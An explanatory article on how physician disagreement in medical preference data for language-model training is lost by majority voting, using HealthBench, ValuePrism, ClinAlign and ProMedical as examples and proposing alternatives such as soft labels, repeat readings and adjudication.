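# Modeling physician disagreement in medical preference data instead of taking the majority vote

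## How physicians' comparisons become a training signal

Medical preference data record which answer to a clinical question a physician judged better. Developers of medical language models use them to train models toward the answers physicians prefer and to grade existing models. The collections have grown large. For example, the Lausanne university hospital CHUV has gathered more than 12,500 expert evaluations from 241 clinicians for its MOOVE platform.

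Physicians often disagree about which answer is better. The usual remedy is to ask several of them and keep the most common choice. This works well if the minority made careless mistakes, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out. But if the minority followed a different and equally defensible approach to the patient, the dataset presents an open medical question as settled. Modeling the disagreement means keeping the votes, in some form, for use in training. This is hard because a careless mistake and a considered dissent are both recorded as one vote for the losing answer.

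### One question, two answers, five votes

In an invented example, a parent writes that her three-year-old has had an earache since last night and has a temperature of 38.2 °C, but is drinking and playing. She asks whether the child needs antibiotics. A language model produces two answers. Answer A recommends seeing a doctor today and starting an antibiotic. Answer B recommends pain relief and two days of waiting, with a doctor's visit if the child gets worse. Of the five physicians who read both answers, three choose B and two choose A.

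A preference pair consists of two answers and a record of which one a physician judged better. Some projects instead ask physicians to rank several answers from best to worst. Most training methods split each ranking into preference pairs, so a ranking of four answers becomes six pairs.

A developer now has to turn the five physicians' choices into one training target. The vote split is the share of the panel that chose each option, here 60% for B and 40% for A. The majority-vote label replaces the individual choices with the most common one, "B is better", so the dataset entry is the same as if all five physicians had chosen B. The developer can instead train on all five choices as separate records, but this applies another voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average share of wins against all the others.

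### From the label to a score, and from the score to a model

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to score answers. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number. No physician ever supplies that number. Training adjusts the scores until preferred answers come out higher than rejected ones, and the link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, a training framework from Xunfei Healthcare, use in its standard form:

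$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the function that converts the difference between them into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.4 and A a score of 0.6. The difference is 0.8 and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, so the predicted probability that a physician prefers B is about 1/(1 + 0.45), or 69%. Equal scores would give 50%, and adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability.

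During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. The penalty is 0.37 at a score difference of 0.8, and falls to 0.05 at a difference of 3, where the probability is 0.95. It never reaches zero at any finite difference, so with the label "B is better", each pass over this pair pushes the two scores further apart until other pairs or the limits of the model hold them back. A difference of about 0.41 would reproduce the physicians' 60 to 40 split, but the majority-vote label records only that B won.

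In the last step, the developer uses the scores to train a language model. Geng and colleagues' model wrote eight answers to each question. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Other developers leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own answer probabilities. Both methods use the same labels, so neither can recover a vote split that was lost during labeling.

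Training against a score favors the higher-scoring answer even when the margin is small, so a model trained on the earache example does not simply learn to give answer B about 60% of the time. GRPO in its usual form also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which can make a small gap change the model as much as a large one. Over many such questions, the model drifts toward recommending the wait, in the same tone it would use if every physician on the panel had agreed.

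### Why 80% agreement can be weak

How much a majority-vote label hides depends on how often physicians disagree, and papers report this in two ways. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two physicians made the same choice, averaged over all pairs of physicians if there are more than two. (The five physicians in the earache case form ten pairs, of which only four agree.) Some of this agreement comes for free. Two people who both favor the same option most of the time will often coincide without reading anything. Chance agreement is the amount one would expect from those habits alone, and *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which compares AI judges of legal answers, lists it next to raw agreement for that reason. Kappa puts the two together:

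$$\kappa = \frac{\text{raw agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives two invented sets of 100 preference pairs. Each pair compares a newer model's answer with an older model's, and the same two physicians judge every pair. There are ten split votes in each direction.

| | Both chose newer | Both chose older | Physicians split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
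|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Set 2 | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

In set 2, each physician chose the newer model's answer in 88 of 100 pairs, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%. Each saw some reason to go against this trend and choose the older answer in the other 12 pairs, but they both chose it in only 2.

Shuffling the order of the answers can raise kappa even when the physicians' votes stay the same. This matters for preference data because datasets usually shuffle the answers so that neither position wins too often. In *Med-RewardBench*, a test of how well models judge answers about medical images, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that option A won 51.3% of the time. If someone shuffles set 2 in the same way and records the votes as "A" or "B", chance agreement drops to 50% and the same votes yield a kappa of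 0.60. A respectable kappa on shuffled pairs may therefore reflect little more than a shared preference for one model's answers or for longer answers.

Kappas from different tasks are also hard to compare. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians marked whether a clinical choice promoted a value, violated it or was neutral. They agreed only 59.0% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa, was 0.527. This was the ordinal version of alpha, which treats adjacent ratings as a smaller disagreement than opposite ones. Two physicians choosing between two shuffled answers would need to agree about 76% of the time to reach the same value.

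### What three medical datasets do with a split vote

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much disagreement a majority vote can hide. The researchers took 7,034 medical questions with paired answers from public chat collections and collected three new physician votes on each pair. They had good reason to replace the old labels, because the physicians agreed with the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. The three votes were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs (three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time) and split two to one on the other 44.8%, or roughly 3,150 pairs. Lyu and colleagues used the majority vote for every pair and called the result the "clinician consensus preference".

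Those shares give a raw agreement of about 70%. With three physicians choosing between two options, kappa could then be at most about 0.40 under the standard formula for several raters, but the paper reports 0.47. A third option such as "tie" would lower chance agreement and could explain the gap, though there is none in the description of the voting. Either way, the agreement is moderate, and many of the votes called "consensus" were two-to-one.

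The majority-vote label then shapes the rubric, a list of 7 to 20 checkable criteria for a good answer. GPT-5.1 drafted each rubric from the question, both answers and the majority's choice between them. One physician revised the draft and another audited the revision, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric (1.34 rounds on average, never more than three). In training, a separate language model scores each new answer against the rubric, and this score replaces a reward model's. For the earache, such a rubric could easily contain "advises waiting two days before antibiotics". It would include the two dissenters' reasons only if a reviewing physician also thought of them.

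The method raised a small model's score from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard portion of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. But training on the unrevised draft rubrics had already raised it to 21.2%, so most of the gain did not require physicians' edits. Lyu and colleagues promised to release the dataset on acceptance but did not mention the individual votes. In late August 2026, the Hugging Face page for *ClinAlign* (2026) did not link to a dataset.

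Med-RewardBench uses physicians' choices as an answer key. The benchmark has 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two model-written answers. Three general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience picked the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Majority vote settled the uncertain cases. Ding and colleagues checked 84 of these cases and found that at least two experts agreed on every answer, but this is no evidence of reliability because at least two of three raters must agree when there are only two options. They also report that all three raters agreed completely on most dimensions, which is informative. However, the cases range from eye angiograms to pathology, and a panel of only general practitioners cannot show where ophthalmologists or pathologists would disagree with one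 another.

Ding and colleagues announced that the data would be released, but again did not mention individual votes. They also did not use physicians' votes to train their fine-tuned baseline models. For the baseline trained on preference pairs, they labeled a large model's answers "chosen" and a small model's answers "rejected".

ProMedical goes furthest in replacing the single verdict. Each question has its own criteria in three groups: weighted points for clinical proficiency, bonus points for qualities such as empathy, and safety vetoes. Two answers are compared first on safety, and the one with fewer violations wins. If they tie, the higher proficiency score decides, and bonus points count only if proficiency also ties. Geng and colleagues trained their reward model on these criteria one at a time, so that it estimates which answer is better on a given criterion.

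Physicians are involved in only part of this process. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the criteria for the roughly 50,000 training questions, with medical professionals correcting batches of 500. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers against those criteria, matching expert evaluation 93.2% of the time, so the training set has no panel votes to release. For the separate test set of 795 questions, physicians from a panel of ten judged each item independently. A third, senior physician settled any conflict, which implies that two physicians reviewed each item first. Geng and colleagues say they have released their datasets, but they describe the test labels as a consolidated consensus and do not mention the separate judgments behind them.

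The reported kappa on that test set is 0.88, far above ClinAlign's 0.47. ProMedical's physicians spent about half an hour on each item checking answers against written criteria, and the kappa is weighted, which gives partial credit for near misses, so the higher figure doesn't show that they agreed more about medicine. Two physicians can agree that an answer withholds antibiotics and still disagree about whether it should. Written criteria move that dispute to the earlier stage of deciding what to reward. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on expert consensus limits the method in controversial areas without clear guidelines.

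For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, two physicians independently labeled each of 1,000 shared items and agreed with a kappa of 0.691. A second-stage check and an automatic consistency filter then determined the released labels, without a third physician to resolve disagreements.

### Four alternatives to the majority vote

A soft label replaces the training target of 1 with a probability estimated from the vote split, such as 0.6 for answer B in the earache case. Annotator-specific heads give a shared model a separate output for each physician, which predicts that physician's judgment. A distributional reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of one number, so it can represent an answer that some physicians rate highly and others reject. An adjudication panel is a group of experts who re-examine cases where the first raters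 disagreed and record an outcome, which may be that the disagreement remains.

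## How much physicians disagree, and over what

Whether a split vote is worth keeping depends on why the physicians split. Two analyses from 2026 seem to conflict on this point. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split no more often on medically unsettled questions than on questions without any uncertainty. But on ValuePrism, the set of 50 clinical dilemmas behind *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, no guideline decided the matter, and physicians split heavily even though they all had the same information.

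### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation among judgments that should ideally be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies their ideas to radiation oncology and gives clinical examples. Level noise is a difference in general strictness or leniency, as when one oncologist consistently outlines larger areas for radiation than another. Pattern noise is a stable difference in how physicians respond to particular cases, beyond their general strictness or leniency. For example, two oncologists might outline most tumors alike and differ only on one subtype. Occasion noise is variation in one physician's judgment of the same case at different times, for example because of fatigue or time pressure.

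The article counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Separating them is useful here because a model can learn a physician's stable views but not the mistakes a physician makes when tired. Level noise matters less for preference pairs than for scores, since a strict physician who dislikes both answers still has to choose one.

Calling disagreement "noise" also presumes that it is error. A clinical school is a group of physicians who share a coherent approach to a condition, though other competent physicians reject that approach. Its members would differ consistently from their colleagues on particular cases, so a statistical analysis would count their views as pattern noise, along with personal quirks.

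There is little direct evidence on the size of each kind of noise. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues screened 2,079 papers for their review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025) and kept 14. None of the 14 discussed noise directly, so the reviewers had to assign the types themselves.

### Breaking down 60,896 judgments

In the part of HealthBench that Borgohain and Mariathas used, each case has a health conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and physicians mark whether the answer meets the criterion. For the earache question, a criterion might be "tells the parent which symptoms need urgent care". The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, with 34 criteria.

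The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders marking at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The observed rate therefore gives a kappa of about 0.36.

A variance decomposition divides the total spread in a set of judgments among its possible sources. Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. The average in their model was about 0.76, and labels with that average have a variance of 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. They then described each judgment as a sum:

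$$\text{label} = \text{overall average} + \text{physician's shift} + \text{criterion's shift} + \text{residual}$$

The physician's shift measures how lenient or strict the physician is in general, the criterion's shift measures how easy the criterion is to meet, and the residual is whatever remains. Suppose a physician is 7 percentage points more lenient than average and a criterion is 17 points harder to meet. The model predicts "met" with a probability of 76 + 7 − 17 = 66%. If the physician marks the criterion as not met, the label is 0 and the residual is −0.66. Fitting the model to all the judgments gives a variance for each component, and the square root of that variance is the size of a typical shift.

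| Component | Variance | Share of total | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 points |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 points |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% | 38 points |

The 2.4% physician component is level noise, meaning differences in physicians' overall pass rates, and it is small. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading habits, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But a small physician component doesn't make physicians interchangeable. If one physician passed only the answers that advised waiting and another passed only those that advised treatment, they would disagree constantly, yet they could have identical pass rates, which would make the physician component zero.

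The data contain a hint of such stable differences. When the researchers added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, the criterion component fell by half. This kind of pattern noise would then account for about 8% of the variance, more than three times the share due to general leniency.

The 81.8% is harder to interpret because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. They read the figure as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but if both graders agree that a poor answer fails a criterion most answers meet, both labels fall far below the prediction and add to the residual.

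The split rate allows a rough correction. Two labels on the same case have a variance of 0 if they match and 0.5 if they differ. On average, 22% of grader pairs disagreed, which gives a variance of 0.11, or about 60% of the total. So disagreement is the largest part of the variance, but at least a fifth of the variance comes from differences between cases that both graders saw the same way.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish lasting differences between physicians from passing ones. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they extrapolate this from repeat readings by the same pathologist. In addition, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, there is no majority, and the question could be one that divides physicians evenly or one on which nine in ten would agree.

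### Missing information and unsettled medicine

Physicians also tagged HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty involved, in a separate consensus process. Uncertainty is reducible if more information about the patient or the question would remove it. It is irreducible if it would remain even with all obtainable information, because medical knowledge does not settle the matter. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases.

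Physicians split on 13.2% of cases without uncertainty, 13.4% of cases with only irreducible uncertainty and 28.0% of cases with any reducible uncertainty. The odds of a split (the split rate divided by the agreement rate) were 0.39 with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 without uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. The odds ratio for irreducible uncertainty, also relative to cases without uncertainty, was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

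Missing information plausibly divides graders. The parent in the earache example doesn't mention whether fluid is draining from the child's ear, which could affect whether antibiotics are warranted. If the model's answer doesn't include a question about drainage, one grader may picture a mild infection and pass the advice, and another may picture a worse one and fail it. Other HealthBench results fit this explanation. The split rate was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of cases about whether to seek more context. In a separate comparison, physicians split on 35.3% of cases tagged as lacking context and 25.8% of cases tagged as having enough.

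The result for irreducible uncertainty is easier to misread because HealthBench's physicians did not have to choose a treatment. Two physicians who would treat the same patient differently can both confirm that an answer "explains that the evidence is mixed". The tagged cases also have the same average split rate, 19.2%, as HealthBench's group of cases on hedging (expressing the right amount of uncertainty), so the tags probably cover only that group. If so, the 1.01 shows that physicians can agree on whether an answer handles an open question properly, but it is little evidence of whether they would agree on what to do.

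Even missing information explained only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and other features explained little more. None of the 300 pairwise comparisons between medical specialties showed a reliable difference. Physicians disagreed more often about answers of middling quality than about clearly good ones, but this is partly true by definition, since there can be little disagreement on a case that nearly everyone passes.

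The researchers also tried to predict splits from the text. They used a Google embedding model to turn each conversation, answer and criterion into a list of 3,072 numbers, and trained a classifier on these. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random split case above a random unanimous one, was 0.485, and guessing would give 0.5. A simpler model with features such as word count reached 0.58, still too weak to be useful, whereas earlier work on retinal images had reached 0.78. General-purpose embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, so they can miss a clinically important difference between two answers on the same topic. A specialized model might capture more of these details. But with one-to-one votes as the target, part of what the classifier had to predict was probably chance.

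### Fifty cases built to divide physicians

The physicians in ValuePrism had to choose a course of action. In one case, a newborn delivered at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, several clinicians think continuing would be disproportionate, and hospital policy and state law permit either course. The physician must either place a central line and continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube today and provide comfort care.

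The developers tried to ensure that physicians would disagree only because their values differed. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones, and each had to offer two roughly balanced options, involve a decision that could not wait, and have no guideline that settled the choice. Each case also includes the wishes of the patient or whoever decides for the patient. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the choice depended mainly on clinical evidence.

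Twenty-five US physicians then judged all 50 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for several raters, was 0.244. In 24 cases, neither option had more than 70% support. The median case split about 18–7, and the middle half of cases ranged from 22–3 to 16–9. Because the developers selected the cases for balance, these figures cannot show how often ordinary clinical questions divide physicians. The panel was also a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centers.

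Pairs of physicians agreed on between 38% and 82% of cases. With 300 pairs and only 50 cases, chance alone would produce a range almost as wide, so the spread is weak evidence of opposing camps.

The physicians' value priorities are better evidence that something stable lay behind the votes. The researchers had tagged each option according to whether it promoted or violated four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For each physician, they fitted the weights that best explained the 50 choices:

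$$\log\frac{P(\text{option 1})}{P(\text{option 2})} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J$$

Each $\Delta$ is how much more option 1 favors that value than option 2 does, and each $w$ is the weight the physician appears to give it. The test rejected equal weights for 11 of the 25 physicians. As a share of each physician's total weight, the weight on autonomy ranged from 17% for one physician to 81% for another.

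Fifty choices are too few to estimate four weights precisely, so the true range is probably narrower than the estimated one. Some of the spread must also be occasion noise, where the same physician answers the same case differently at different times. Its size is unknown because nobody answered a case twice. Still, a physician who repeatedly sides with the patient's wishes is following a priority, and we would need a reason to think that priority wrong before calling it an error.

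### The models' answers

In January 2026, the researchers put the same dilemmas to 12 language models, ten times each, with settings that allow the answers to vary. The answers varied very little between repeats. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, added in July, did so on 92%.

The models were also no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005 across models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. If a model's varied answers reflected the physicians' disagreement, they should have varied more on a 13-to-12 case than on a unanimous one, and the researchers found no sign of this. However, the near-zero average is weaker evidence than it looks, because most models hardly varied at all.

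The researchers also tested other explanations. Ten of the models still recommended one option in about 99% of responses when the prompt no longer told them to choose. The models did respond to the relevant facts. Paraphrasing the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of recommendations in three models, while reversing the values, for example by giving the patient the opposite wish, changed 23%.

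Comparing repeated answers from one model with single answers from 25 people isn't quite fair, because one physician asked ten times might be just as consistent. But a physician's patients can seek a second opinion from another physician, while everyone who uses a model that always gives the same advice gets that advice. The models' written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option, but they didn't show how many physicians would have chosen the other.

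### What the clinicians in MedHELM agreed on

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led collection of medical benchmarks, reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.43 between clinicians, another figure often cited for physician agreement. This kind of ICC estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rated rather than from raters ranking them differently. Twenty clinicians rated subsets of 56 model outputs (31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions) for accuracy, completeness and clarity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the three scores and rescaled each clinician's results to remove differences in strictness.

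The 0.43 is the reliability of the average of two clinicians' ratings. For a single clinician, the standard conversion gives 0.43/(2 − 0.43), or about 0.27. The two-clinician estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.59.

The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), attributes the modest agreement to "inherent subjectivity" in clinical assessment. That may be right, but the study did not test it. Clinicians may have interpreted "completeness" differently, and an ICC also drops when the outputs are similar in quality, because there is less real difference to detect.

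MedHELM's ICC of 0.43 measures how much clinicians agree about which outputs are better, while the 2.4% physician share in HealthBench measures how much physicians differ in strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore compare two different things when they call the 0.43 substantially higher than their own 2.4%.

### Which questions divide physicians

The HealthBench and ValuePrism results are compatible because the physicians did different tasks. In HealthBench they checked an answer against a criterion someone else had chosen, often with details about the patient missing, while in ValuePrism they had the details and had to decide which value should take priority.

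How much the same physicians agree can depend on what they are asked to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged model answers to a shared set of 200 questions. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer was correct (average pairwise kappa of 0.612), but much less on how difficult the questions were (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208). Unlike correctness, which has a medical reference point, difficulty depends on whom the physician imagines answering.

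Agreement also varies with the clinical cases used. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring the same responses agreed 77% of the time on cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching program, and 88% on emergency-room cases. These figures aren't corrected for chance, so differences in chance agreement could explain part of the gap.

When clinicians write their own criteria, some of the disagreement that a shared list hides reappears. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of the same AI outputs made with different clinicians' rubrics. The median Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two rankings order their items, was between 0.38 and 0.57 across experiments. Without ties, that range means two clinicians' rubrics put roughly 70% to 80% of pairs in the same order. The remaining pairs would receive opposite preference labels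 depending on whose rubric a developer used.

These results suggest that disagreements over whether an answer is correct or meets a criterion come largely from missing details, borderline answers and careless mistakes. More information or more graders should reduce them. Disagreements over ratings such as difficulty or completeness often reflect different standards, which clearer instructions can bring closer together. When physicians have the relevant facts and choose between defensible plans, their disagreements depend more on stable priorities, and a bigger panel will measure those disagreements more precisely but not resolve them.

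A preference pair can mix all of these. In the earache example, one physician may choose answer B because answer A gives the wrong dose, and another because she would rather wait before prescribing. The physicians in ClinAlign, who also compared whole answers, agreed about 70% of the time, which is between HealthBench's 78% and the roughly 62% implied by ValuePrism's kappa.

Neither HealthBench nor ValuePrism covers the dispute in the earache case very well. HealthBench's graders did not choose treatments, and ValuePrism's reviewers removed cases that depended mainly on clinical evidence. Yet clinical schools often disagree about how much a treatment helps and for which patients the benefit is worth the risk.

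## Telling error from legitimate difference

A preference dataset shows how each physician voted but rarely why. The 3–2 split over the child's earache could have any of six causes, and each should be handled differently in training.

| Cause | In the earache case | What to do in training |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A physician misreads the child's age or clicks the wrong answer | Average over more votes |
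| Lack of skill | A physician who rarely sees children prescribes because she doubts her own judgment | Give her votes on such questions less weight |
| Missing patient information | One physician pictures fluid draining from the ear and another does not | Add the fact to the question and collect new votes |
| Unsettled evidence | Physicians read inconclusive trials differently | Keep the split until better evidence arrives |
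| Different values | One physician cares more about shortening the pain, another about side effects | Keep the split |
| Local resources or payment | The nearest doctor is hours away, or the clinic earns a fee for each visit | Add the resources to the question, and discount votes that follow the fee |

Averaging votes cancels out occasional slips, but most of a panel can lack the same skill, and then each additional vote makes the wrong answer look more certain. The last row covers both distance to a doctor, which affects which plan is best for the child, and a fee, which affects only which plan is best for the clinic. There is no reason for a model to learn from the fee's effect.

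### When clinicians override software

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, draw up a similar list for software that recommends treatments. A clinician who does something else overrides the recommendation, which gives the developer a preference pair of two actions instead of two answers. The paper sorts overrides into five types, each with its own consequence for the system:

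- Context: the clinician knows something that is missing from the record, such as that the patient skips his pills. The system needs a fuller description of the patient.
- Judgment: the clinician has the same information and disagrees, for example because the patient's potassium is too high for the drug. This updates the reward model.
- Workflow: the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools. The developer leaves the override out of the preference data.
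- Protocol: a clinic rule takes precedence, such as a required sign-off from cardiology. The system adds the rule to its description of the organization.
- Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. This updates a separate model of what each clinician can do, and may prompt the software to offer more guidance.

The framework is a proposal from a company, Altitude, based on a single live deployment. Singh and colleagues say validation is underway but report no results yet.

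Singh and colleagues' main example concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, which guidelines recommend for heart failure and which lower the risk of hospitalization for it by about 26%. Suppose the software advises 50 primary care physicians to start the drug, and 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they doubt their own skill, perhaps having never started a patient on it before. A model that counts votes would rank referral higher, by 35 to 15, and would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

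Their remedy is to make the influence of each choice depend on the clinician's competence:

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

Here $r$ is the software's recommendation, $a'$ is what the clinician did instead, and $R$ is the score of an action for a given patient and organization. Capability, $\kappa$, runs from 0 to 1 and can vary by clinician, by area of medicine and over time. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a multiplier, $\beta$, on the score difference. When two actions' scores differ by 0.8, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one is 69% with a multiplier of 1 and 55% with a multiplier of 0.25. Under the model, a clinician with a small multiplier chooses almost at random, so her choices have little effect on the estimated scores.

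Whether this rescues the drug depends on $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, for which the paper gives no values. It puts the capability of the hesitant majority at about 0.2. Let the other 15 physicians have a capability of 1, and let $\beta_0$ be 1. If $\beta_1$ is 2, each hesitant physician counts for 1.4 and each confident one for 3, so referral still wins by 49 to 45. If $\beta_1$ is 4, they count for 1.8 and 5, and the drug wins by 75 to 63. (The training objective also weights each record by $\beta$. If that comes on top of the formula, a $\beta_1$ of about 0.8 is enough.)

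It is harder to determine which clinicians are capable. The system first holds the scores fixed and rates each clinician by how well the scores predict her choices. It then updates the scores using those ratings and repeats both steps. If everyone started with equal weight, this could go wrong in the paper's example. The first scores would favor referral, so the 35 physicians who referred would look capable and the 15 who started the drug would not. Singh and colleagues therefore base the initial ratings on credentials and experience, and check the finished model against patients' outcomes. They concede that without an outside check, the procedure could settle on a bias that clinicians share.

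A minority school of clinical thought faces the same risk. Scores learned from the majority predict its members' choices poorly, so the system would rate them as less capable and give them less influence in the next round. The formula also assumes that each action has one true value in a given situation, which does not allow for two defensible plans. A developer who uses the idea should rate physicians on questions with settled answers rather than on agreement with the panel.

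A separate objection is that Singh and colleagues let an action's score depend on the clinic's contract, because a referral brings in money where insurers pay per visit. But they also want the model to learn that starting the drug is clinically correct, and a score that changes with the contract makes this harder to learn.

### Show the physician the same case again

Researchers can test for mistakes first, because a misplaced click has no clinical reasoning behind it to discuss. The easiest check is to show the same physician the same case twice.

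*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared diagnoses by 115 pathologists, who each read 60 slides from a set of 240, with a reference diagnosis agreed by three experts. The pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of readings. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, a pattern of abnormal cells that raises the risk of later cancer. On one atypia slide, 13 pathologists diagnosed atypia, 9 diagnosed a benign sample without atypia, and 5 diagnosed ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

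Differences in skill explain only a little of the disagreement. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson and colleagues had pathologists read the same specimens on two occasions. Borgohain and Mariathas report that for atypia, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 59%). The rates were much higher for invasive cancer (92%) and DCIS (84%), according to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a study of a newer imaging method. Much of the disagreement over atypia is therefore probably due to individual pathologists being inconsistent. The exact share can't be calculated from the 48% and 53% figures, because the first measures agreement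 with an expert panel and the second measures agreement with oneself.

Having the same physicians judge the same pairs twice separates occasion noise from stable differences between physicians more cleanly. Suppose physicians disagree with one another on 30% of pairs and with their own earlier choices on 12%. Occasion noise accounts for about 12/30, or 40%, of the disagreement, and stable differences account for the rest. The two readings should be several weeks apart, with the answers in a new order the second time, because physicians who remember a case tend to repeat their earlier choices.

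Having physicians judge a sample of the pairs a second time is enough. Repeating all 7,034 pairs in ClinAlign would take about 21,000 more judgments, while repeating a random 200 would take 600. The sample has to include unanimous pairs, because physicians will change their minds on some of those too.

A physician may change a vote because the case is close, not because of carelessness. Tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and pathologists have to draw lines across it. A physician who finds two plans almost equally good may also choose differently on different days. The developer should average over more votes for both careless slips and close calls. With slips, the average approaches the answer the physician would give with full attention, while with close calls it estimates how close the call is.

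Physicians can also help find the doubtful cases. Elmore and colleagues' participants matched the reference in 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as difficult, so a developer could collect a difficulty rating with each vote and use it to choose which cases to have read again.

### Supply the missing fact and ask for reasons

If physicians still disagree after a second reading, they may be picturing different patients. In HealthBench, missing information more than doubled the odds of a split. A developer can ask each physician what she assumed and which fact would change her choice, then add that fact and collect new votes. If the votes converge, the physicians already agreed on the medicine. The pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study saw only one slide per case. In practice they could have asked for more slides or special stains, which might have resolved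 some of their disagreement.

The original, incomplete question is still useful for training because real patients leave things out. But the better response may be to ask for the missing fact, and if neither answer in the pair does, the vote split is weak evidence of which plan physicians prefer.

If the split remains, the physicians should explain their choices. Their explanations can change the vote. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen expert breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland judged ten difficult slides for atypia. Some of them then discussed the slides at two meetings and voted again. The vote on one slide went from 9–4 in favor of atypia to 11–0. Another stayed almost evenly split, at 7–6 before the meetings and 5–4 after. A third went from 10–3 in favor of atypia to 6–3 against, which would have reversed a majority-vote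 label.

Lower attendance at the vote on that third slide can't explain the reversal. Even if all four absentees had originally seen atypia, at least three of the nine people who remained must have changed their minds. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have deferred to a persuasive colleague. Collecting written reasons before any discussion makes it easier to tell which, and structured adjudication builds on the same idea.

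Physicians' reasons for their votes also help separate lack of skill from considered disagreement. Singh and colleagues suggest one-click options such as "not comfortable initiating" and "patient preference". But people can invent a respectable reason after voting, so a developer should compare the reason with the physician's other votes. Someone who says she wants to spare children side effects should also choose the milder treatment in other cases where the benefit is small.

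### Check guidelines and outcomes

Some physicians dissent for reasons that are out of date. If a current guideline answers the question and the dissenting physician has no reason specific to this patient, the developer can treat the vote as an error. But a physician who withholds a recommended drug because the patient has high potassium may be applying the guideline better than her colleagues. If guidelines conflict or permit both plans, the developer can't use them to decide which vote is wrong.

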